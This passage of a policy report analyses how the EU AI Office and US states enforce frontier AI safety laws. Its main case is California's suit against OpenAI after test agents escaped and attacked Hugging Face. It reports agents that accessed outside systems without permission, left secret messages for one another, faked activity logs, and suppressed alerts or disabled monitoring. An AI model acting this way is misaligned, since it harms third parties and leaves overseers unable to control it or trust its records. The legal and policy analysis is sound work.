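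Supporters answered that the existing situation was worse. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the committee that there were no consistent requirements for safety testing and no reliable standards for who was qualified to do it. It argued that a standing public body could set and update audit standards. Omidyar Network, an investment and grant-making group, similarly argued for letting the state choose the goals and independent experts check whether companies met them.

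TechNet objected to an earlier version of SB 813, which would have created a seven-member commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that any seven people could know enough about AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. The final law drops the commission and gives the work to the Government Operations Agency. The agency must align its criteria with existing standards where practicable, and accept audits prepared for similar requirements elsewhere if they meet California's.

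These changes address most of TechNet's complaint for now. A developer could use one well-designed audit in both Illinois and California, and it has no duty to satisfy California's criteria. The complaint would largely apply again if the legislature adopted the November recommendations, because California would then have compulsory standards of its own. The states could reduce the problem by recognising one another's licensed auditors and agreeing on a common report, even if they still disagreed about how safe a model has to be.

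## How does the European Union enforce similar duties?

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, supervises AI developers, tests their models, orders changes and imposes fines, all without first going to court. *Article 88, EU AI Act* gives it exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. A national regulator can ask the Commission to use these powers but can't use them itself.

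The duties began on 2 August 2025. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission gained powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026, including powers to investigate developers, order corrective measures and impose fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, but the delay doesn't affect the powers over general-purpose models.

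### From a warning to a request for documents

A case can begin with a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. A majority of the members must vote for the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The Commission then decides whether to investigate.

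The Commission can also act without an alert. The AI Office has opened a confidential whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on another company's model, as 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes.

The next step is usually a request for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can require the safety documents that the Act makes developers write, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. The article doesn't require the Commission to suspect a breach, so it can use these requests for routine checks.

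### Testing the model

If the documents don't show whether a developer has complied, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risk, even when the developer has answered every question. The office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before an evaluation. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

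Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a procedural regulation adopted in July 2026, evaluators may receive the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the evaluators' work. This makes it harder for the developer to learn the test questions and train its next model to pass them.

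The Commission chooses the experts, so a developer can't look for a lenient one, as it could in Illinois. When assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

### Orders to reduce risk or withdraw a model

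The European Commission's *Article 93* lists what the Commission can request from a developer:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

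These requests work as orders, because the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply.

The list omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk. If the Commission learned from a developer's documents that the developer had never assessed whether its model could carry out cyberattacks, it could fine the developer for breaching Article 55, but it would apparently have to evaluate the model before ordering measures to reduce the risk. Oddly, the Act doesn't require an evaluation before the Commission orders a model's withdrawal, only that the order be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence for such a drastic step.

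Many cases may end in a negotiated agreement. The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" before the Commission requests a measure. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Such an agreement could fix a problem sooner than a fine would.

The procedural regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it makes a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning the evidence points to one at first sight. Developers may challenge this power because Articles 90 to 94 and 101 don't mention interim measures, and the Commission adopted the regulation under clauses that authorise only detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines.

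### Procedural rights and fines

Article 94, reproduced in *EU AI Act*, gives developers the procedural rights in an earlier EU regulation on product safety checks. The Commission must explain the exact grounds for a measure and tell the developer how to challenge it. It must first give the developer at least 10 working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

Fines involve a longer procedure. The Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, with business secrets removed. The Commission then decides the case itself.

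*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a developer only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover for large companies, is the same for ignoring an information request or refusing access to a model as for breaking a safety duty.

A developer can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of 10 years, not counting time spent in court.

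### The Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but leaves most of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the EU published it in July 2025. Developers can choose to follow it to show compliance, but it doesn't replace the law, as the news site Arab48 explains. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

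A company that signs this chapter promises to:

- write a safety framework, follow it and give the AI Office access to it;
- assess risks from mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation;
- decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are within that limit;
- use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions;
- protect its models from theft;
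- send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards;
- report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm.

The American laws cover many of the same topics, but the Code gives the regulator more information. The AI Office receives a detailed report on each model, while state officials mostly read what developers publish. The Code also counts a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, as an incident that the developer must report within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

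The Commission promises companies that sign the Code a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The AI Office mainly checks whether a signatory is following the Code, so the company doesn't have to justify its whole approach. Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine. But signing doesn't protect a company from investigation.

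A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties and must show that it meets them in another adequate way. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with the Code and explain any gaps. The Commission also warns that the company may receive more requests for information and model access.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are on the Commission's published list of signatories to the Code, according to Arab48. When the Code opened for signature in summer 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to prove compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

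### Enforcement so far

During the first year, the AI Office relied on meetings with developers, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as "a first tool of choice" and says they will continue. The office plans to use its formal powers when the dialogues aren't enough.

The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act on 24 August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported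 the requests on 26 August.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety and security, independent evaluations, and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in the compliance dialogues. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

Although the AI Office titled the document "Simple request for information", Article 91 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't. By contrast, a simple request about certain AI products carries no duty to reply, as Mondaq explains.

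In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, discussed the requests at a summit in Dublin. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The questions concerned the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

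The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible investigation, which is more accurate than calling them an investigation, as some news outlets did. Virkkunen said they covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models. These topics closely match those of the August safety requests, so they may well be the same requests.

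The Commission was still reviewing companies' answers in October. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have ordered a formal evaluation, restricted a model or fined a developer under these powers.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The models in the summer's incidents broke out during testing, and the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied to the incidents.

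An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, have warned that the current rules leave Europeans unprotected during testing.

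The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better than it fits the Act's wording. A rule against loss of control would be much less useful if it didn't apply when a developer lost control. But a company could reasonably argue that an accident during testing doesn't put a model on the market. The Court of Justice may have to decide. American state laws are clearer on this point because they expressly cover large developers' internal use of their models.

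### A supervisor compared with a prosecutor

The table follows a case through both systems.

| Stage | European Commission | State attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Getting records | Can request them to check compliance, and fine a developer that refuses | Uses general subpoena powers |
| Testing a model | Can demand access, including to weights | No such power in the AI laws |
| Stopping a release | Can order restriction, withdrawal or recall | Would need a court order under another law |
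| Proving a breach | Must show intent or negligence | Penalty clauses mention neither |
| Imposing a penalty | Decides itself, subject to court review | Must persuade a court |

The Commission's main advantage is that it can judge a developer's safety measures as well as its honesty. Even if a developer followed its published framework, the Commission could find that it had failed to mitigate a systemic risk. The Commission could also order the model off the EU market. That order wouldn't affect sales elsewhere, and the developer could leave the EU instead of changing its model.

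The American design protects better against an unfair or inactive enforcer. An attorney general has to convince an independent judge before a company pays anything, while the Commission investigates, decides and sets the fine itself, and judges can review its decision only afterwards. One state can also act if another doesn't, but no other authority in Europe can step in if the Commission decides not to enforce the rules.

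### Doubts about the Commission, and its answers

The AI Office may have too few people for its work. It employs around 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Before the new powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe put the total at 140, with only 40 working on AI safety. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Benifei says staffing is nowhere near enough for the risks.

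The Commission points to the outside experts it can call on, including the Scientific Panel and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist it has appointed to advise on testing. It is also building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These steps help with technical judgements, but advisers can't replace full-time staff who read filings and prepare cases that will survive an appeal.

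Political pressure is harder to measure. Most of the leading developers are American, President Trump opposes regulating them, and earlier EU investigations of technology companies have angered the US government. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, so it has more reason than an independent regulator to avoid a dispute. Benifei has asked it to guarantee the AI Office "political backing" and "operational independence". Virkkunen replied that the Commission is ready to take "all necessary steps". Its record under other laws is more persuasive than that promise. In July 2026, it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms.

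The American government can also obstruct enforcement more directly. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export-control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. If American law forbids a developer to share its model, the developer might have a good defence against a fine for refusing access. The Commission could still keep the model off the European market, but that would also deprive European companies of it.

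Even without such obstacles, a model could be out of date before a full case ends. The AI Office may have to request documents, consult the member states, arrange access, run tests and hear the developer's reply before the Commission orders anything. Interim measures and binding commitments are the Commission's best answers to this problem, but it has not yet used either on an AI model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier calls the rules "fully fit for purpose" and says they have already made developers hand over information, though he declined to give details.

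The Code also gives developers a lot of influence over their own supervision, because each signatory writes its own framework and sets its own limit for acceptable risk. A regulator that mainly checks compliance with the Code could end up enforcing a company's preferences, as American prosecutors do. The AI Office can avoid this by questioning the limit, since the legal duty to mitigate systemic risk doesn't depend on what the company promised. To do that well, it needs evidence that doesn't come from the developer, so the new test environments matter more than their modest publicity suggests.

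## What does California's lawsuit against OpenAI show about enforcement?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, which also led the EU's AI Office to question the company. The state relies on two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances, and SB 53 may play no part in the case. No court has ruled on the allegations, so for now the lawsuit is better evidence of which laws a prosecutor finds useful than of whether OpenAI broke them.

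### From the attack to the lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. AI agents running on those models left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

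State attorneys general wrote jointly to OpenAI in August. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that 15 states besides California have demanded that the company preserve its records of the attack. The demand is useful because SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep test logs.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into OpenAI in early September and served the company with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. The subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into security incidents at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Bonta sued only 47 days after serving it, probably in part because he was dissatisfied with the company's response.

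### What the state alleges, and OpenAI's reply

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by saying that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The office also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

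The state criticises OpenAI for removing protections from models during tests. That isn't necessarily careless, because testing what a model can do requires switching off the filters that would stop it. The stronger allegation is that OpenAI did this without adequate containment and missed signs, weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped. The state says OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

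OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes his office as referring to "at least 80 cyber incidents". But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the figure comes from OpenAI's own reports and doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. At least one other incident affected an outsider. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics, according to Myrow's account of the complaint.

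Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. His office says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri denied stonewalling and said the company had briefed the office several times. He added that OpenAI had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Both accounts of the company's cooperation could be true, because a company can give briefings, where it chooses what to say, without producing the records a subpoena demands.

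Pusateri told CBS News that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The company also points to its actions since the attack, which *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) lists as a technical report, a separate independent report, notices to affected organisations and stronger safeguards.

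The independent report doesn't settle the state's main allegations, because it leaves out much of what the state has to prove. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how well the company's safeguards worked or how it responded to the incident.

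A lawsuit gives Bonta a way to get that evidence. In discovery, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, and a judge can settle disputes over what OpenAI must hand over. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that this could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". A settlement could keep much of that evidence from the public.

### Why use general law?

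The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns lawsuits by public officials to end a public nuisance.

Under the UCL, the state can treat a violation of almost any other law as an "unlawful" business practice, so Bonta could base a UCL claim on a breach of SB 53. LawAI, a legal research institute, expects a similar approach to a California law on disclosing training data, which has no enforcement clause of its own. SB 53 does have one, so OpenAI might argue that the state must use it. But SB 53 leaves duties under other laws intact, which weakens that argument.

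It isn't clear whether Bonta has taken this route. The caption doesn't cite SB 53, and neither Smalley nor IBTimes UK mentions it in describing the claims. The state also seeks the UCL's penalty instead of SB 53's much larger one. These facts suggest that there is no separate SB 53 claim, but SB 53 could still be one of the laws behind the "unlawful" claim, because a caption doesn't have to list every law that a UCL claim relies on.

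Some of the allegations closely resemble breaches of SB 53. If the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke were part of its published safety framework, the state could accuse it of failing to follow that framework. For example, OpenAI may have broken its commitment on misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, which was also at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because hundreds of agents were running at once. OpenAI could answer that a test isn't a deployment, and the state would have to show which version of the framework applied in July.

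The UCL probably makes the misleading-statement claim easier too. It isn't limited to statements about catastrophic risk or a framework, as SB 53's ban on false statements is, and it has no matching exemption for good faith. Bonta can therefore challenge a general assurance about secure testing without proving that it concerned catastrophic risk. Under the UCL, courts generally ask whether a statement was likely to deceive the public. OpenAI could still argue that its statements were accurate when it made them, or too general to mislead anyone.

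The nuisance claim concerns the danger itself. Under California law, a public nuisance affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing threatens businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this harm outweighs the tests' social value. OpenAI could reply that testing dangerous abilities before release makes the public safer. That is a good argument for testing, but it does little to justify weak containment. OpenAI could also argue that nuisance law doesn't fit a risk that comes from software and has no fixed location.

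### Small penalties, but broader court orders

The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The two named defendants are OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so one violation by both would cost them $5,000 in total. Each would have to commit 200 violations for their combined penalties to reach $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

| | UCL | Public nuisance | SB 53 |
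|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | $2,500 per violation from each defendant | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Court orders | Injunction against the unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice | Order to end the nuisance | None, except in whistleblower cases |
| Recovery of money | Restitution; the state also seeks profits from the alleged misconduct | None in the form of restitution or profits | None |
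| What the state must prove | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice | Unreasonable harm to a community or many people | One of four kinds of breach |

The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. Counting each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack would bring it to $3.5 million. If the court counted every person who saw a misleading statement, 100,000 people would mean $500 million, but the state would have to prove that the statement was misleading and persuade the court to count that way.

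IBTimes UK describes restitution as restoring what a company acquired through unfair competition, which fits the remedy better than Smalley's description of it as returning money that people and organisations lost. Hugging Face, for example, may have spent a lot on repairing its systems, but OpenAI didn't receive that money. Disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, could be worth more, but the state would have to connect those profits to the misconduct. That could be difficult because the attack involved an unreleased model.

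The injunction is probably the most important remedy. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* says it would force OpenAI to use monitoring systems and secure testing environments. SB 53 doesn't set technical requirements like these. If Bonta wins, a judge could use general law to impose the sort of safety standard that California's legislature left out of SB 53.

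OpenAI may argue that an order is unnecessary because it has already strengthened its safeguards. The state can point to later problems. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wrote that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The judge would need enough technical advice to write an order that stayed useful as models changed.

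### Did OpenAI have to report the attack under SB 53?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident support his conclusion.

| Category | Does the Hugging Face attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Access to model weights | No. This category requires death or bodily injury, and no injury was reported |
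| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Almost certainly not. A cyberattack without human oversight is the right type of conduct, but the reported harm is nowhere near the scale of a catastrophe |
| Loss of control | No. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but no injury was reported |
| Deception of the developer | Possibly |

In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the deception category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found all of its requirements uncertain. The agents had got round OpenAI's restrictions, but it wasn't publicly known whether they had tried to hide what they did. METR's report, published in late August after Snow testified, strengthens the case for deception. According to Mission Local, it described agents leaving secret messages for one another and faking parts of their activity logs.

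SB 53's exclusion for tests probably doesn't apply, because it covers only tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking ability, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that OpenAI had planned for an attack on a real company.

The hardest requirement is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought the attack was too far removed from mass injury or enormous property damage to meet that requirement easily. They also pointed out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase its potential for harm. The state could answer by quoting OpenAI, which called the attack a "warning shot" and said that agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

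Based on the later evidence, the first two requirements are probably met, but the third is still debatable. Snow's conclusion may be right, but he stated it with more certainty than the law supports. His office doesn't enforce SB 53, and a court could disagree with his conclusion.

Whether OpenAI filed a report anyway doesn't appear to be public. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says OpenAI "revealed the event itself", but a public announcement isn't a report to the state. SB 53 makes incident reports confidential, so the answer may come out only through the lawsuit.

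If the attack was reportable, the deadline is uncertain too. The reporting clause, reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident". If that period began with OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, the report would have been due by 5 August. OpenAI might argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only when it learned that the agents had faked their logs, which could make the deadline later.

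The problem OpenAI reported in October may fit the deception category better. Disabling monitoring is close to the statute's wording about subverting a developer's controls, and the agents that did this were in internal use. The state would still have to show that the agents used deceptive techniques and that their behaviour demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk.

### OpenAI's promises from its 2025 restructuring

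Bonta also has influence over OpenAI that he doesn't have over most developers, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* argues that this power covers OpenAI's assets even though the nonprofit was incorporated elsewhere. The power lets the attorney general investigate transactions and make a charity use its assets for their intended purpose.

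Bonta was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. As a condition of his approval, he signed a binding agreement that committed OpenAI to security measures, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico.

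This agreement could help Bonta in ways that SB 53 doesn't. If the committee has to review models before OpenAI tests them at scale, Bonta could use its records to find out whether anyone questioned the containment plan. If OpenAI bypassed or misled the committee, he might ask a court to enforce the agreement. These uses are inferences. The complaint's caption cites neither the agreement nor charity law, although the state is suing the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation as well as the company that runs the business.

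The agreement shares a weakness with safety frameworks, because OpenAI might have kept its promise to have a review even if the committee wrongly approved the tests. The agreement also binds only OpenAI, so Bonta would need another way to get similar commitments from Anthropic, Google or Meta. A restructuring that needs a state's approval gives the state a rare chance to bargain for safety promises, but legislators can't rely on every developer needing that approval.

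### Does SB 53 have a gap, or does general law complete it?

Supporters of a stronger law see the attack as proof of a gap. SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. His claim is hard to test because SB 1047 never took effect, but its outside audits might have found weak containment sooner. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan raised a broader concern at the August hearing, saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

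After the attack, OpenAI also asked for changes to SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the law to require monitoring of frontier models, during training and evaluation, for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. The proposal is good evidence that the current law doesn't deal clearly with this type of incident, though OpenAI benefits if any new duties apply to its rivals.

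The Office of Emergency Services has defended SB 53's narrower scope, telling Mission Local that the law isn't meant to require a report of every security breach at an AI company. On this view, SB 53 handles transparency about the most extreme risks, while the UCL, nuisance law and data-security laws deal with other harm. The lawsuit partly supports this view, since Bonta sued about four months after the attack and is seeking remedies that SB 53 doesn't provide. Other states have also used general law against OpenAI. At least eight have sued over alleged harm from its chatbot, according to the Associated Press.

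General law, however, is a poor substitute for early reporting. California learned of the attack because the victim detected it and two companies disclosed it publicly. A smaller victim might not have noticed the attack or known which developer's agents were responsible. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident that became public only months later. If the state had received a short report in May, it could have asked about OpenAI's containment before the July attack.

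Lawsuits also treat similar companies unevenly. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, so OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit. But it isn't a strong legal defence, because the incidents may differ in severity and a prosecutor can't sue everyone at once. Myrow suggests that an order against OpenAI could send a signal to its rivals. The order would bind only OpenAI, though, while a reporting rule would apply to every frontier developer from the start.

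General law is therefore more useful for remedies, and the case that it leaves a gap is stronger for reporting. Arnold and Llerena recommend making incidents reportable when they reveal unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking or biological capabilities, or security failures, even if nobody is hurt. They would allow a brief notice at first and a fuller report later, so that staff could concentrate on stopping the incident. A broad version of this rule could flood the state with reports of minor malfunctions, but a narrower one could require notice only when a developer's agents enter someone else's systems without permission. That would have covered the Hugging Face attack without any argument about deception or catastrophe.

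## Can federal action or constitutional challenges block state enforcement?

Congress could block state enforcement of frontier AI laws by passing a statute, and a court could block it by ruling that a law violates the US Constitution. As of early December 2026, neither appears to have happened to SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. President Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order, but an executive order can't repeal them.

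### Why an executive order can't repeal a state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Its basis is the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which places the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by saying in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also find that a federal law preempts a state law by implication, for instance because a company can't obey both. An agency's regulations can also preempt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power to make them.

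An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, and by itself it doesn't bind a state legislature or attorney general. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order supports his point, because it directs the president's advisers to draft a bill to preempt state AI laws, which would be unnecessary if the order already preempted them.

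### What the December 2025 order does

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and uses five measures against state laws until Congress adopts one.

| Means | What the order directs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | A Justice Department task force must challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy | A judge has to agree that the law is unconstitutional, preempted or otherwise unlawful |
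| A list of "onerous" laws | The Commerce Department must publish it and refer some laws to the task force | A listed law remains in force |
| Funding conditions | Commerce must deny listed states some federal broadband money; other agencies must consider conditions on their grants | Conditions apply only as far as federal law allows |
| A federal disclosure standard | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider one that preempts conflicting state laws | Congress created the FCC to regulate communications, so its power over AI models is doubtful |
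| A policy statement on deception | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal law preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs | The frontier AI laws don't require such changes |

The list is a threat to frontier AI laws. It must include laws that may compel developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment, and the Commerce Department could try to put SB 53 in that category. This requirement is in tension with the order's plan for the FCC, since a federal disclosure standard would also compel developers to disclose information.

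The grant conditions target enforcement most directly. An agency could offer a state money in return for a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law while the grant lasts. The state wouldn't have to repeal the law, but developers could ignore it for a few years. Voters in California, New York and Illinois elect their attorneys general separately from their governors, so a governor who wanted the money might have trouble making that promise. Courts have also generally required Congress, not the president, to authorise conditions on federal grants.

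The order's other main legal argument is that some state laws regulate beyond their borders and so interfere with interstate commerce. This argument has been weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though most of the pork it affected came from other states. The frontier AI laws also apply equally to developers inside and outside the state.

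### What federal officials have done so far

None of the federal actions in Broadband Breakfast's account of the year targets SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The Justice Department went to court over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a law against algorithmic discrimination that the order criticises by name. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the same law. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a milder one based mainly on notice. The lawsuits may have contributed to that decision.

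The FTC's statement was due by 11 March 2026. On 1 July the commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft, which argued that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A court would decide the preemption question for itself. The draft's theory is also hard to apply to a law that mostly requires companies to publish and follow a safety plan.

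The White House had more success opposing a Utah bill by letter. HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A state House committee approved it without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House then told the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. Such pressure works best on legislators from the president's party, but Democrats govern California, New York and Illinois, which have already passed their laws.

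Some supporters of the president's policy may not object to this type of law. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that praises his record on AI, says a federal framework should distinguish protections such as transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

### The bills in Congress

The simplest form of preemption, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, failed in July 2025 when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill. Later proposals would limit the states but add federal duties in exchange.

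| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on state enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Removed from the 2025 budget bill | Would have halted state AI laws with no federal replacement |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June 2026, since split into separate bills | Would block state laws on how developers build models for three years, unless Congress renewed the ban |
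| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | In House committees since July 2026 | Would replace state frontier duties with federal ones that state attorneys general could choose to enforce |
| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan plans to revise it | Outline only | Would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one |

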